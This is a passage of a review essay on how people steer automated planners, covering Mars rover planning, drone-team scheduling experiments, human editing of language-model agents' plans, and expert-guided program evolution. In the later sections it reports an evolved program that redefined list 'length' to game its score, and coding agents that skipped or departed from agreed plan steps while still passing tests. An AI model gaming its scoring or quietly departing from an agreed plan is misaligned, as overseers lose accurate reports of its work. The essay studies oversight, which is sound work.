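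Sometimes users wanted to break a rule temporarily, for example to try an arrangement before resolving its conflicts. MAPGEN didn't allow this because its planning engine couldn't calculate the possible times in a plan that contained a contradiction. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on but never built it.

In *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble*, Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues (2006) describe NASA's next planning tools, for the Phoenix lander and the Mars Science Laboratory rover. They drew on their experience with MAPGEN, feedback from its users, and 90 days of observation by specialists in how people use computers. They concluded that it can be disconcerting when activities move for no apparent reason, even if the program is correcting a mistake, so moving activities as little as possible evidently hadn't been enough.

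In the new design, the program lists the violations in a plan and tries to explain them, but it repairs them only when the user clicks "Fix Violations". It then marks each activity it has moved, and the user can undo the changes. Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy (2011), in *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)*, later criticised many planning tools for not letting people experiment without fear of losing work.

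Users of the new tools can also leave a violation in place. This is sometimes correct, because mission staff may authorise an exception or find an error in the program's rules, and there isn't time to update the program that day. But a plan on the screen may now be invalid, so someone has to read the list of violations and decide which ones matter.

### Whether the plans got better

The only published figure for the improvement is an estimate by mission staff, reported by SpaceNews in 2004, that MAPGEN increased science by between 20% and 40%. Kanna Rajan, who led the project, and the development team passed on the estimate, with no explanation of how the staff arrived at it or what they counted as science. If they counted observations, ten a day would have become 12 to 14. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, who also helped develop the system, write in *MAPGEN* that engineers could build more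 complex plans and achieve more science in less time, but they give no measurements.

By 2006, according to Aghevli and colleagues, the rover teams had produced nearly 2,000 plans with MAPGEN and its companion tools. They probably wouldn't have kept using a program that regularly failed under time pressure. But the teams had trained on MAPGEN and their daily process depended on it, so their continued use doesn't show that its plans were better than hand-made ones.

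In *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009) looked back from the operations side after five years. They credit the process and its tools with automating enough drudgery to avoid staff burnout. This judgement doesn't come from MAPGEN's developers, but it covers the whole set of tools rather than MAPGEN alone.

All of this evidence comes from a working mission, and the people who built the software reported most of it. Nobody planned the same Martian day with and without MAPGEN, so there is no controlled comparison like the one the routing project's unguided runs provided.

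A later comparison would have been possible, since Aghevli and colleagues ran a newer version of the planning engine on archived rover plans. Researchers could have given the same days' requests to operators using only the old editor, operators using MAPGEN, and "plan all" working alone. Counting the observations in each plan would have tested the claim that MAPGEN increased the amount of science. Scientists could also have rated the plans without knowing how each was made, which would have covered the preferences that nobody could encode.

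## Operators prompted to replan for a team of drones

Someone supervising a team of drones may have half a minute to settle a plan, whereas the rover teams had most of a day, and the targets keep moving while she reads the schedule. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this kind of steering in simulators, where they could compare missions with and without a person's changes, a comparison nobody made with MAPGEN.

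### Four vehicles and a planner

Cummings, How and colleagues describe the main simulator, OPS-USERS, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. One operator supervises two unarmed drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. Together they must find hidden, moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. Only the operator can identify a target as hostile or approve a missile launch.

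The drones divide the tasks by auction. Each drone calculates how much a task would add to the value of its own plan and bids that amount, and the highest bidder gets the task. If tracking a tank would add 6 points to one drone's plan and 9 to another's, the second drone takes it. With four drones and ten tasks, the auction takes less than a second.

When the vehicles have no other tasks, they search for targets. The program divides the map into cells and stores the probability that each contains an undiscovered target. When a vehicle observes a fraction f of a cell, the program multiplies that cell's probability by 1 − f, so a 10% chance falls to 5% once a vehicle has looked at half the cell. Because targets move, the program also spreads probability between neighbouring cells over time, so an area that a vehicle has already covered slowly becomes worth searching again.

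Each vehicle chooses the path most likely to reveal new targets, but it looks only four waypoints ahead because the number of possible paths grows exponentially. With five possible directions at each waypoint, for example, there would be 625 paths of four steps and about 390,000 of eight. With such a short horizon, a vehicle can keep searching nearby cells and miss a better area across the map. The operator can correct this by clicking on the distant area to create a search task, which the vehicles then bid for along with the other tasks.

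The operator also decides which tasks go into the plan. The planner can usually offer a better schedule about every ten seconds, but the vehicles don't receive the new tasks until the operator approves them. When a schedule is ready, a button turns green and a sound plays. Pressing the button opens a comparison screen with three shapes representing the current schedule, the proposed one and a working copy. The more colour a shape contains, the more that schedule accomplishes. The operator can accept the proposal, keep the current schedule, or drag an omitted task into the working copy to see whether the planner can fit it in. In the first experiment this screen replaced the map, so operators couldn't watch their vehicles while they compared schedules.

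### The cost of frequent prompts

In that experiment, 31 people each ran three ten-minute missions after about half an hour of training. The researchers held back most of the planner's new schedules so that prompts to replan came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports that rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and lowered the performance of the whole system. In surveys after the missions, about 35% of participants said they were frustrated with the planner (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*).

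To respond to each prompt, the operator has to look away from the map, judge a schedule and then work out what has changed in the meantime. If that takes ten seconds, prompts every 30 seconds take up a third of the operator's time, and prompts every two minutes take up a twelfth. Software agents that ask for approval at every step put their users in a similar position.

Only nine of the 31 operators consistently looked at new schedules when prompted. The other 22 ignored some or all of the prompts. The 2010 paper links poor results to operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly at times they chose, which added to their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

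### Nine operators and a perfectly obedient one

To find out what the operators contributed, Cummings and colleagues compared the nine who followed the prompts with a "perfectly obedient" operator. This one person ran 27 missions, accepting every proposed schedule, generally within half a second, and never creating a search task unprompted. These missions served as the unguided runs. The nine changed the proposed schedule about 30% of the time.

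With prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, the nine operators covered up to 30% more area than the obedient operator, but at 120 seconds there was no significant difference. They also found 20% to 50% more targets at every interval. They didn't measurably improve target tracking, which the planner already managed 79% to 99% of the time, and they didn't destroy more hostile targets. Tracking requires fast, exact calculation from many positions at once, and an operator could affect it only indirectly, by sending vehicles to look for lost targets.

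The obedient operator's results also show that human workload did not cause all the harm from frequent replanning. She spent almost no time accepting schedules, yet her vehicles covered less area when she replanned more often. This is at most a tendency, because the overall effect of the interval was not statistically significant. Cummings and colleagues suggest that it arose because vehicles search only when they have time to spare, and each approval gives them new tracking and attack tasks. The nine operators' lead at the shorter intervals may therefore have come partly from restoring the searching that frequent replanning had displaced.

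Unlike the obedient operator, the nine both changed schedules and created search tasks, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The search tasks seem the more likely source of the extra targets, since they direct vehicles beyond their four-waypoint horizon, much as the routing users' mobilities focused a search. If so, a planner that looked further ahead might match the operators, though it would need a great deal of computing.

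A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out 22 of the 31 participants. Cummings and colleagues write that they considered only the other nine because these were statistically better performers. Choosing people for their good results exaggerates what people in general contribute. Suppose the nine found 15 targets for every ten that the obedient operator found, and the other 22 found eight each. The average for all 31 would be about ten, so adding a human would have gained almost nothing. The comparison doesn't show whether the 22 did better or worse than the obedient operator.

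The nine may have been better suited to the task to begin with, just as patients who take every pill in a medical trial may be healthier to begin with. There is still a reasonable case for focusing on them, because they followed the instructions and an experiment on working with a planner needs people who work with it. They played more video games than average and none had military experience, although the researchers had in mind a single soldier controlling the vehicles from the field. The result shows that some people can add a lot to this planner's searching, and Klau and colleagues described their guided searches in the same way. The paper's abstract is less careful and reports improvements of up to 50% from humans guiding the planner.

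In later experiments on the same simulator, Clare (2013, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*) found that people who often play computer games tended to trust the planner too much. Gamers whom Clare primed to trust it less performed 10% better than gamers primed to trust it more. So the nine may have done well because they looked at schedules when prompted but still rejected or changed many of them.

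### Letting operators set the rate

If fixed prompts come too often for some operators, one remedy is to let each operator choose how often they appear. Clare, Maere and Cummings added a dial that could set the interval anywhere from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Twenty-nine people who had some practice on the simulator each ran three 15-minute missions. The dial started at 30 seconds in one mission, 45 in another and 120 in the third.

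Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions (62%), and in those missions they changed the setting between two and three times on average. The intervals below are averages over the whole mission and exclude ten missions in which the operator switched the prompts off at some point.

| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it (of 29) | Mean interval | Median interval |
|---|---|---|---|
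| 30 seconds | 12 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect, meaning that the starting value pulled operators' choices towards it. But the averages combine operators who left the dial alone with operators who moved it. The two groups can be roughly separated by assuming that the ten excluded missions were spread evenly over the three starting values. On that assumption, operators who moved the dial averaged about 95 seconds whatever the starting value, so the default apparently had its effect mainly through those who never moved the dial.

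That reading fits an earlier summary of the same experiment, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, in which Maere, Clare and Cummings wrote that operators favoured particular intervals wherever the dial started. The two accounts can both be true of different people, though they sound contradictory. Individual choices also varied a lot, so not everybody would accept 95 seconds as the ideal interval.

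Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the dial started at 30 seconds. They destroyed more hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds than at any other starting value. The area they covered didn't differ significantly between starting values.

It is unclear why a 30-second start did harm. The starting value had no significant effect on how often operators opened the comparison screen, so those who began at 30 seconds were not, on average, reviewing many more schedules. The interval operators chose didn't correlate with any measure of performance. Frequent sounds and flashing buttons may distract people even when they don't respond. The maps may also have differed in difficulty. Clare and colleagues describe the three scenarios as similarly difficult, but if each starting value always came with the same map, a slightly harder map at 30 seconds would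 have produced the same pattern.

The operators' workload, measured as the share of the mission they spent busy, was about the same for all three starting values, whereas shorter intervals had meant more work in the first experiment. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let people regulate their own workload. That is plausible, but this experiment had no group without a dial, and its participants, sixteen of whom had taken part in an earlier experiment, were more practised. The nine operators who followed the prompts in the first experiment also showed no significant difference in workload between intervals, even though they had no dial.

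The interval an operator set on the dial correlated fairly weakly with how often she replanned. The correlation was 0.325, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in rank order, although Clare and colleagues describe the two as closely aligned. They also acknowledge that the dial didn't improve performance overall. If the workload result holds up, the dial's main benefit would be to protect operators from overload, but only if the starting value suits those who never change it.

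### An aid that drew attention to the whole schedule

Operators who are prompted less often have more time, but they may spend it on the wrong part of the plan. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found signs of this in a different simulator, where one person supervised four drones attacking a list of targets. Each attack had to happen within a set period, but an operator who was running late or expected to be overloaded could ask headquarters to postpone it. Headquarters almost always agreed if the request came at least 15 minutes ahead, and never agreed at the last moment.

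Twelve people took part, three with each of four planning aids:

- Manual: a table listing targets, deadlines and the next action for each drone.
- Passive: the same information on a coloured timeline.
- Active: the timeline, with predicted periods of high workload highlighted and a suggested change to relieve each one.
- Super-active: the timeline, with the computer arming and firing weapons itself unless the operator stopped it, for which she had up to 30 seconds.

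Each operator ran a calm mission with seven unexpected events and a busy one with 13. In the calm mission, the type of aid made no significant difference. In the busy one, people with the active aid scored lower than those with any other, including the plain table. The researchers had expected the active aid to support collaboration between the operator and the computer. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) explain in the full report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, that the active aid's picture of future bottlenecks led people to try to optimise all four drones' schedules at once, when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes.

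The aid made this an endless job because each suggestion resolved only the immediate conflict. Suppose two drones are due to fire at noon, and the aid suggests moving one attack to 12:10. If a third drone is due to photograph bomb damage at 12:10, accepting the suggestion creates a new conflict, with its own highlight and another request to headquarters. The aid's predictions for the next five minutes were also very likely to be right, but those for 10 or 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable. The display showed them all the same way, and under pressure operators treated them as equally certain. They spent time on problems that might never have arisen and missed deadlines that were already close.

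The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. With only three people per aid, one poor operator could lower a whole group's results. The overall difference between aids was not statistically significant (p = 0.076), and there was no significant evidence that the aid's effect depended on how busy the mission was. In the busy mission, people with the active aid asked for more postponements, which fits the explanation, but that difference was also borderline. A larger experiment could test the explanation directly by giving some operators an aid that showed only the next five minutes.

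Two operators' flight paths illustrate how people coped with too much to do. One concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets and let a drone stray slightly into a dangerous area. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for almost five minutes before noticing, missed six targets and sent another drone through a threat area. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that temporarily neglecting some of the drones works better than dividing attention evenly. The researchers picked these examples after the fact, but the examples agree with the full report's finding that drones spent most of their waiting time waiting for operators to realise they needed attention.

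According to Mitchell and colleagues, the super-active aid, which took over more of the work, gave the best results on several measures, but people using it destroyed more targets that they should have spared. Headquarters sometimes removed a target from the list during the mission, and the operator then had to stop the attack. The right to veto actions protects against mistakes only if the operator checks each action. Operators wrongly destroyed only eight targets in the whole experiment, seven of them in the busy missions, and the difference between aids was not statistically significant.

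### Changing the objective during a mission

All of these operators worked with a planner whose objective stayed fixed. In another OPS-USERS experiment, described in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let some people change the objective while the mission ran. The five possible goals were covering area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten people could select only one goal at a time, ten could select any combination, and ten had the planner's original, fixed objective.

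A selected goal had a weight of 1 in the planner's calculation, and most unselected goals had a weight of 0.05. Destroying targets had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner wouldn't schedule attacks without permission. Suppose plan A covers 80% of the area and tracks 20% of the known targets, while plan B covers 30% and tracks 90%. If the planner multiplies each share by its weight and adds the results, the two plans score as follows:

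| Selected goals | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Tracking | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.20 |

An operator who cares about both goals but can select only one has to keep switching between the first two rows. Operators limited to one goal at a time changed the objective an average of 28.3 times per 20-minute mission, compared with 12.4 times for those who could combine goals.

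Each person ran one mission with constant orders and one in which the orders changed every five minutes. The first of these changing orders was to search as much area as possible without destroying anything, and the last was to destroy all hostile targets. Over the whole changing mission, the three groups didn't differ significantly in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed, even though being able to change the objective should have helped most there. The single-goal group did find more targets in the first five minutes, when the orders put searching first, so a crude control worked well for a simple order.

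It may also have encouraged errors. The three people who destroyed a target while their orders still forbade it were all in the single-goal group. If the type of control made no difference, the chance of all three being in that group would be about 3%, and the chance of all three being in the same group, whichever it was, would be about 9%. Clare and colleagues suspect that constant switching created more chances to slip, but say they can't rule out inexperience or poor training.

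People who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than either of the other groups, and they were better than the fixed-objective group at relabelling unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. The accuracy result is fragile because its overall test only just reached significance (p = 0.046) and treated each person's two missions as independent observations, which overstates the evidence from 30 people.

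The same group also gave the highest ratings to their own performance and confidence, although their missions went no better than anyone else's.

Reminding people of their goals may have mattered more than giving them a new control. Participants found 11% more targets in the mission with changing orders, whichever version of the planner they had. Clare and colleagues suggest that the regular new orders reminded people of the priorities. They leave open whether anyone chose better weights than a good fixed setting. A program that changed its own weights whenever new orders arrived would have been a useful comparison, since the orders stated the priorities plainly.

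More control didn't make the planner easier to understand. One participant who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". Another, in the single-goal group, couldn't see why the planner left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed to be idle. The MAPGEN operators also faced refusals they couldn't explain. Changing a weight lets operators set the planner's priorities but doesn't show them which limit is blocking the plan.

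Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Forest and others in which six people planned drone missions in advance, with up to 15 minutes for each plan. The instructions encouraged them to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the mission time. The best plans by those two measures came from a version of the planning tool that did not let people change the objective, yet participants gave their highest ratings to the version with the most control. They explained afterwards that they had also considered things the two measures left out, such as how much risk to accept.

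## People editing and supervising a language-model agent's plan

A language-model agent, which carries out a task in many steps using tools, can write its plan in ordinary sentences. Its user can reword or delete a step without learning special controls like the drone operators' dials and weights. In a study with 248 people and six everyday tasks, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps.

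### Two places to step in

The agent first drafted a numbered plan, with sub-steps under each main step. It then turned each main step into a single action, such as a bank transfer or a flight booking, and carried out the actions in order. The researchers simulated the bank, airline and other services.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan by rewording, adding, deleting or splitting steps. Another supervised the execution and could approve each action, send feedback or specify a different action. A third group did both. The fourth only judged the agent's work, so its results show how the agent performed without guidance.

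All participants started from the same six plans, three with flaws and three without. The researchers rated each final plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered the whole request with all necessary details. They also measured execution accuracy, the share of runs that ended with the right result.

The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model was already old when the study came out, and by late 2026 it is several generations behind. But some of the problems came from the surrounding software, including the rule that each main step produces only one action. A newer model in the same software would still have to write its plans to fit that rule.

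### Results task by task

In this table, a range in the third column covers the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Rating of original plan | Average rating after editing | Correct: neither | Correct: supervising only | Correct: editing only | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
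| Book a TV repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Averaged over the six tasks, execution accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Editing significantly improved the plan for the currency task but significantly worsened the plans for the repair, alarm, flight and trip tasks. Even so, only the alarm task ended with significantly fewer correct results when people could edit the plan, and only the currency task ended with significantly more.

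These figures may slightly understate the harm from editing, because He and colleagues left out four people who produced low-quality plans for more than three of the six tasks.

In the currency task, editing the plan lets the agent finish a request it had left incomplete. The request was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars, then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps, logging in and conducting the transactions. The second step contained both trades but could produce only one action, so the agent logged in, bought the euros and stopped. The user clicks "split step" at the dollar sale, which makes the sale a third main step, and types a heading. The agent can then log in and make both trades.

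About 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan ended up with both trades, compared with none of the 127 who couldn't. So the edit worked, but almost nine in ten of those who could edit either didn't make it or didn't get the right result afterwards, even though a tutorial had explained the rule about one action per step. People who noticed the missing sale while supervising the execution had no way to add a step.

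He and colleagues don't print any of the harmful edits, so this example is invented, based on their alarm task. The user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at eight in the evening instead. The agent's plan is correct: set the weekday alarm, cancel it for Thursday, and set a new one for Thursday evening. Suppose the user deletes the second step, thinking the third makes it redundant. On Thursday the alarm will now ring both morning and evening.

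Participants used the delete button 394 times, compared with 183 times for adding steps and 126 for splitting them. Deleting a step also removed its sub-steps, and some participants asked for an undo function. In the alarm task, 92% of participants who had to accept the plan got the right result, but only 79% of those who could change it did.

Deleting a step was sometimes the right edit. The TV-repair plan ended with a step for notifying the user, which matched none of the available actions, and in the published example the agent responded by booking the same repair twice. Removing that step would have improved the plan, but the plan's average rating fell after people edited it.

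Supervising the execution clearly helped only with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose the first itinerary offered, which didn't match the request. A supervisor could compare the itinerary with the request and tell the agent to take the second one. About 28 of the 124 supervisors got a correct result, compared with 6 of the 124 people who couldn't supervise.

Supervisors had the best chance of correcting the agent in the trip task, because the mistake appeared on the screen and they could replace the action before it took effect. Even so, more than three quarters of them ended up with the wrong trip. In the currency task, the agent left out a sale, so supervisors had no action to reject. In the alarm and flight tasks, the agent was right at least 95% of the time on its own, so there was little to fix.

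A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. Of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 ended with the wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

### Trusting a plan that looks right

People have calibrated trust when they trust what is right and distrust what is wrong. After the planning stage, He and colleagues asked each participant whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted a "yes" as calibrated if the plan had the top rating, and a "no" as calibrated if it had a lower one. After execution, they asked a similar question and compared the answer with the result.

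Participants' trust in the plans matched the ratings about half the time in every group. Trusting all six original plans would also score 50%, and most people came close to doing that. In the two groups that couldn't edit, about 87% trusted the sound plans and 86% to 89% trusted the flawed ones. Being able to edit didn't significantly improve calibration on any task, and it made calibration worse on the alarm task, perhaps because some people spoiled a good plan and went on trusting it.

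One weakness of the score is that a plan's rating sometimes predicted the outcome poorly. The credit-card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, so trusting it counted as a mistake, yet 78% of its untouched runs succeeded. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where He and colleagues write that the agent can't complete the task without that step. Trusting the Japan plan counted as good judgement, but only 6% of its untouched runs succeeded.

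The currency task avoids this problem because the plan had a low rating and never worked unless someone edited it. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it before it ran, and 52% to 56% still trusted the result afterwards, even though the dollar sale had never taken place. Seeing the outcome therefore made people more sceptical than reading the plan had.

The currency plan is hard to correct because none of its sentences is false. It lists both trades in the right order and with the right amounts. People can find the fault only by working out how the software will turn each step into an action, much as MAPGEN's operators had to guess at orderings they couldn't see. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

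People also struggle to judge plans that they carry out themselves. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) showed 126 people pairs of model-written plans for answering maths and trivia questions. Participants chose the plan they thought would help more, then followed one of the two, chosen at random. Their preferences matched the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to prefer short plans and plans that echoed the question's wording, but neither feature predicted which plan helped.

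Experience with a model doesn't necessarily correct this if people never learn whether it was right. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants without such feedback were as easily persuaded by a model that had been wrong in the last four trials as by one that had been right. Someone approving a plan is in a similar position, because the outcome comes only after the approval.

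Visible failures are much easier to act on. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily caught defects that made a check fail, but often missed defects that didn't, while remaining confident. They were checking finished code rather than plans, but a plan that hasn't run can't fail a check either. He et al. suggest that the agent could simulate a run first, so the user can see the likely result before deciding where to step in.

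### Newer agents and shared plans

In several later systems, the plan is a document that the person and the agent share. The biggest reported gain is in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Microsoft prototype whose users can edit the plan before work starts, interrupt the agent, take over its web browser and approve risky actions. On 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, the system answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with help.

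However, the helper was a second language model playing the user, and it had a human-written solution plan for each question. It also supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent didn't produce one. The experiment therefore shows that good information can help an agent, but it didn't test whether real users would have that information or notice where the agent needed it. The researchers also ran a study with 12 real users but didn't measure their success rates.

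In a second version, the helper had no solutions but ran on a stronger model than the agent, and the system succeeded 42.6% of the time. When the agents ran on that stronger model without a helper, the system scored 42.5% on a different set of GAIA questions. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but replacing the agent's model might have achieved as much as adding a helper with a stronger model.

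*Cocoa* (2024) describes a system that lets researchers rewrite an agent's steps, correct its intermediate results and take on some steps themselves. Sixteen researchers compared it with a chat window running the same GPT-4o agent, using open questions from their own projects. They rated *Cocoa* easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat window, but equally useful. These questions have no answer key, so the ratings are the only measure of the outcome.

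Two experiments from 2026 used newer models and checked what the agents did. In *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 planned simple kitchen tasks, such as setting a table, for a two-armed robot. Each of 35 people tried three interfaces. One hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one let people inspect and edit every movement. People felt significantly more in control with the editable plan than with the hidden one, but the robot's success didn't differ significantly between interfaces.

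The editable plan also took more effort than the displayed one, although the difference was significant only for the easiest task, clearing the table. As with the alarms, people gained little from being able to adjust a plan that already worked. But everyone could watch a simulated run before using the real robot, so people who couldn't see the plan could still notice a mistake and reword their request. That may have reduced the benefit of editing. The study could also have missed a modest effect because it had 35 participants and scored success only from 0 to 3.

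*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) is a study of programmers reviewing a coding agent's plans before it starts work. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, using Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They planned one feature in the coding agent's ordinary planning mode and the other in Waypoint, which highlights the plan's assumptions and lets people comment on particular passages.

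Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. Developers felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they didn't do significantly better on a quiz about the plan and the code.

The agents then implemented all 32 plans without further help, and the researchers ran another 16 implementations with no plan. All 48 passed every test of the features' required behaviour, so planning made no difference by that measure. But the tests didn't cover everything, and one implementation passed even though the agent had stopped before making the planned changes to the web and mobile apps.

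In both experiments, more control again did not measurably improve results. But neither experiment deliberately gave people a mix of sound and flawed plans, so they can't show whether people still damage good plans or overlook bad ones as often as they did with GPT-3.5-turbo.

Developers did use the plans to ask for things the original request had left out. One wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the days remaining displayed, and the agent built it. Felder and colleagues traced 51 requests of this kind, along with requests for tests and particular ways of writing the code, from the accepted plans into the finished work. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 without it.

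Something other than better human review may explain the difference. Waypoint also instructs the agent to check its work against each agreed criterion and record the evidence, and the two sets of requests differed. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in the ordinary mode were about testing, final checks or working in small increments.

The seventh came from a developer who wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code. The accepted plan called for a shared module to handle them. The agent created the module, connected one place to it and changed the others individually. The code still passed every test, so someone would have had to compare it with the plan to notice the difference.

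## Experts steering program evolution by language models

A language model evolving computer programs can produce hundreds of them in a single run, each with its own code, score and explanation, whereas a user who edits an agent's plan has only one plan to read. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve normally evolve programs without human help once a run has started. A newer system, EvoMaestro, lets an expert intervene during the search.

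### A population of programs

To start AlphaEvolve, a person supplies an initial program and a function that scores any program automatically. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks a parent program from its database, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit, giving the passages to replace and the new code.
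4. The system applies the edit and scores the new program.
5. It adds the program and its score to the database, and the loop repeats.

The evolved program can be the answer itself or a method for finding one. In Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, each program typically gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for a mathematical object, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to the model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. AlphaEvolve developed an algorithm that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

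ShinkaEvolve, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) introduced in *ShinkaEvolve*, divides its programs into islands, groups that evolve mostly separately so that one early success doesn't take over. It picks an island at random, then a parent from that island. In one version, a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

s × 1/(1 + n)

where s lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the program's score, and n is the number of children it already has. A strong program with s = 0.9 and five children gets a weight of 0.15. A mediocre one with s = 0.5 and no children gets 0.5, so the search is more than three times as likely to try it next.

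### Edits that a person can read

In ordinary evolutionary search, mutations are random, so a person can judge only the result, but a language model can give a reason for its edit. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model writes that an image classifier with three processing blocks is too small, then proposes six blocks and a training method that discourages overfitting. An expert can disagree with that reasoning, or see that a low-scoring program contains a good idea spoiled by a bug. The expert can also tell the model far more in words than by picking one picture out of 15.

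Reading the idea also helps people catch programs that cheat. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve. One found that a program had defined its own kind of list, with a new meaning of "length", to get a better score.

The best evidence that a stated idea can change the result comes from a hint given before a run. Georgiev and colleagues wanted the smallest possible set of points in a q × q grid such that every grid point lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to at most q log q. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, and it immediately found such sets. If q is 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million. This is one problem with a known answer, and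 the hint revealed how good that answer was, which an expert steering a search on an open problem seldom knows.

### A display with too much and too little

For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight software engineers and graduate students before building their system. Each explored a finished ShinkaEvolve run of about 50 programs while thinking aloud. The participants found the display overwhelming, yet couldn't use it to answer their main questions: which strategies the programs used, which were promising and how the search was going. One said there was "lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". The model's short descriptions of its edits were on the screen but easy to miss. Two participants who found them called them the most helpful information on the display.

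Participants also wanted to intervene, though not all the time. One asked for automatic generation "with checkpoints where you can intervene at any time", and two others said the right amount of involvement depends on the problem. The researchers had asked directly about pacing and control and shown sketches of the suggestion and merging tools, so some of these wishes were prompted.

The mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study already worked with something like checkpoints, looking at a new experiment several times on the first day and then about once a day or less. They steered mostly by stopping an experiment, changing its scoring or instructions, and starting another version. Over three months they created more than 2,300 experiments, and one mathematician complained that telling them apart was "really difficult". Because AlphaEvolve scores the programs itself, its users avoid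 the hundreds of judgements that tire people in classical interactive evolution, but they still have to keep track of what they have tried.

### Suggest, merge, ban and pause

EvoMaestro shows the programs as a tree, with summaries of their strategies and a chat assistant that explains code. An expert can intervene in four ways:

- Suggest: the expert picks a parent and describes a change in ordinary language, and the model writes a new program accordingly. The system offers a draft suggestion.
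- Merge: the expert picks two programs, and the model combines their ideas in a new one.
- Ban: the expert stops a program from becoming a parent again.
- Change the pace: the search runs freely, pauses between generations or makes one program at a time. The expert can also request, say, 20 new programs and come back later.

When an expert starts merging a program, EvoMaestro recommends others to combine it with. It rates each candidate from 0 to 1 for quality and for difference from the first program, then by default weights difference at 60% and quality at 40%. A candidate with top quality but little difference (1.0 for quality, 0.2 for difference) scores 0.52. A weaker but very different one (0.6 and 0.9) scores 0.78 and ranks higher. The formula doesn't measure whether two strategies would work well together, so the expert has to judge that.

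### Twelve people compare two displays

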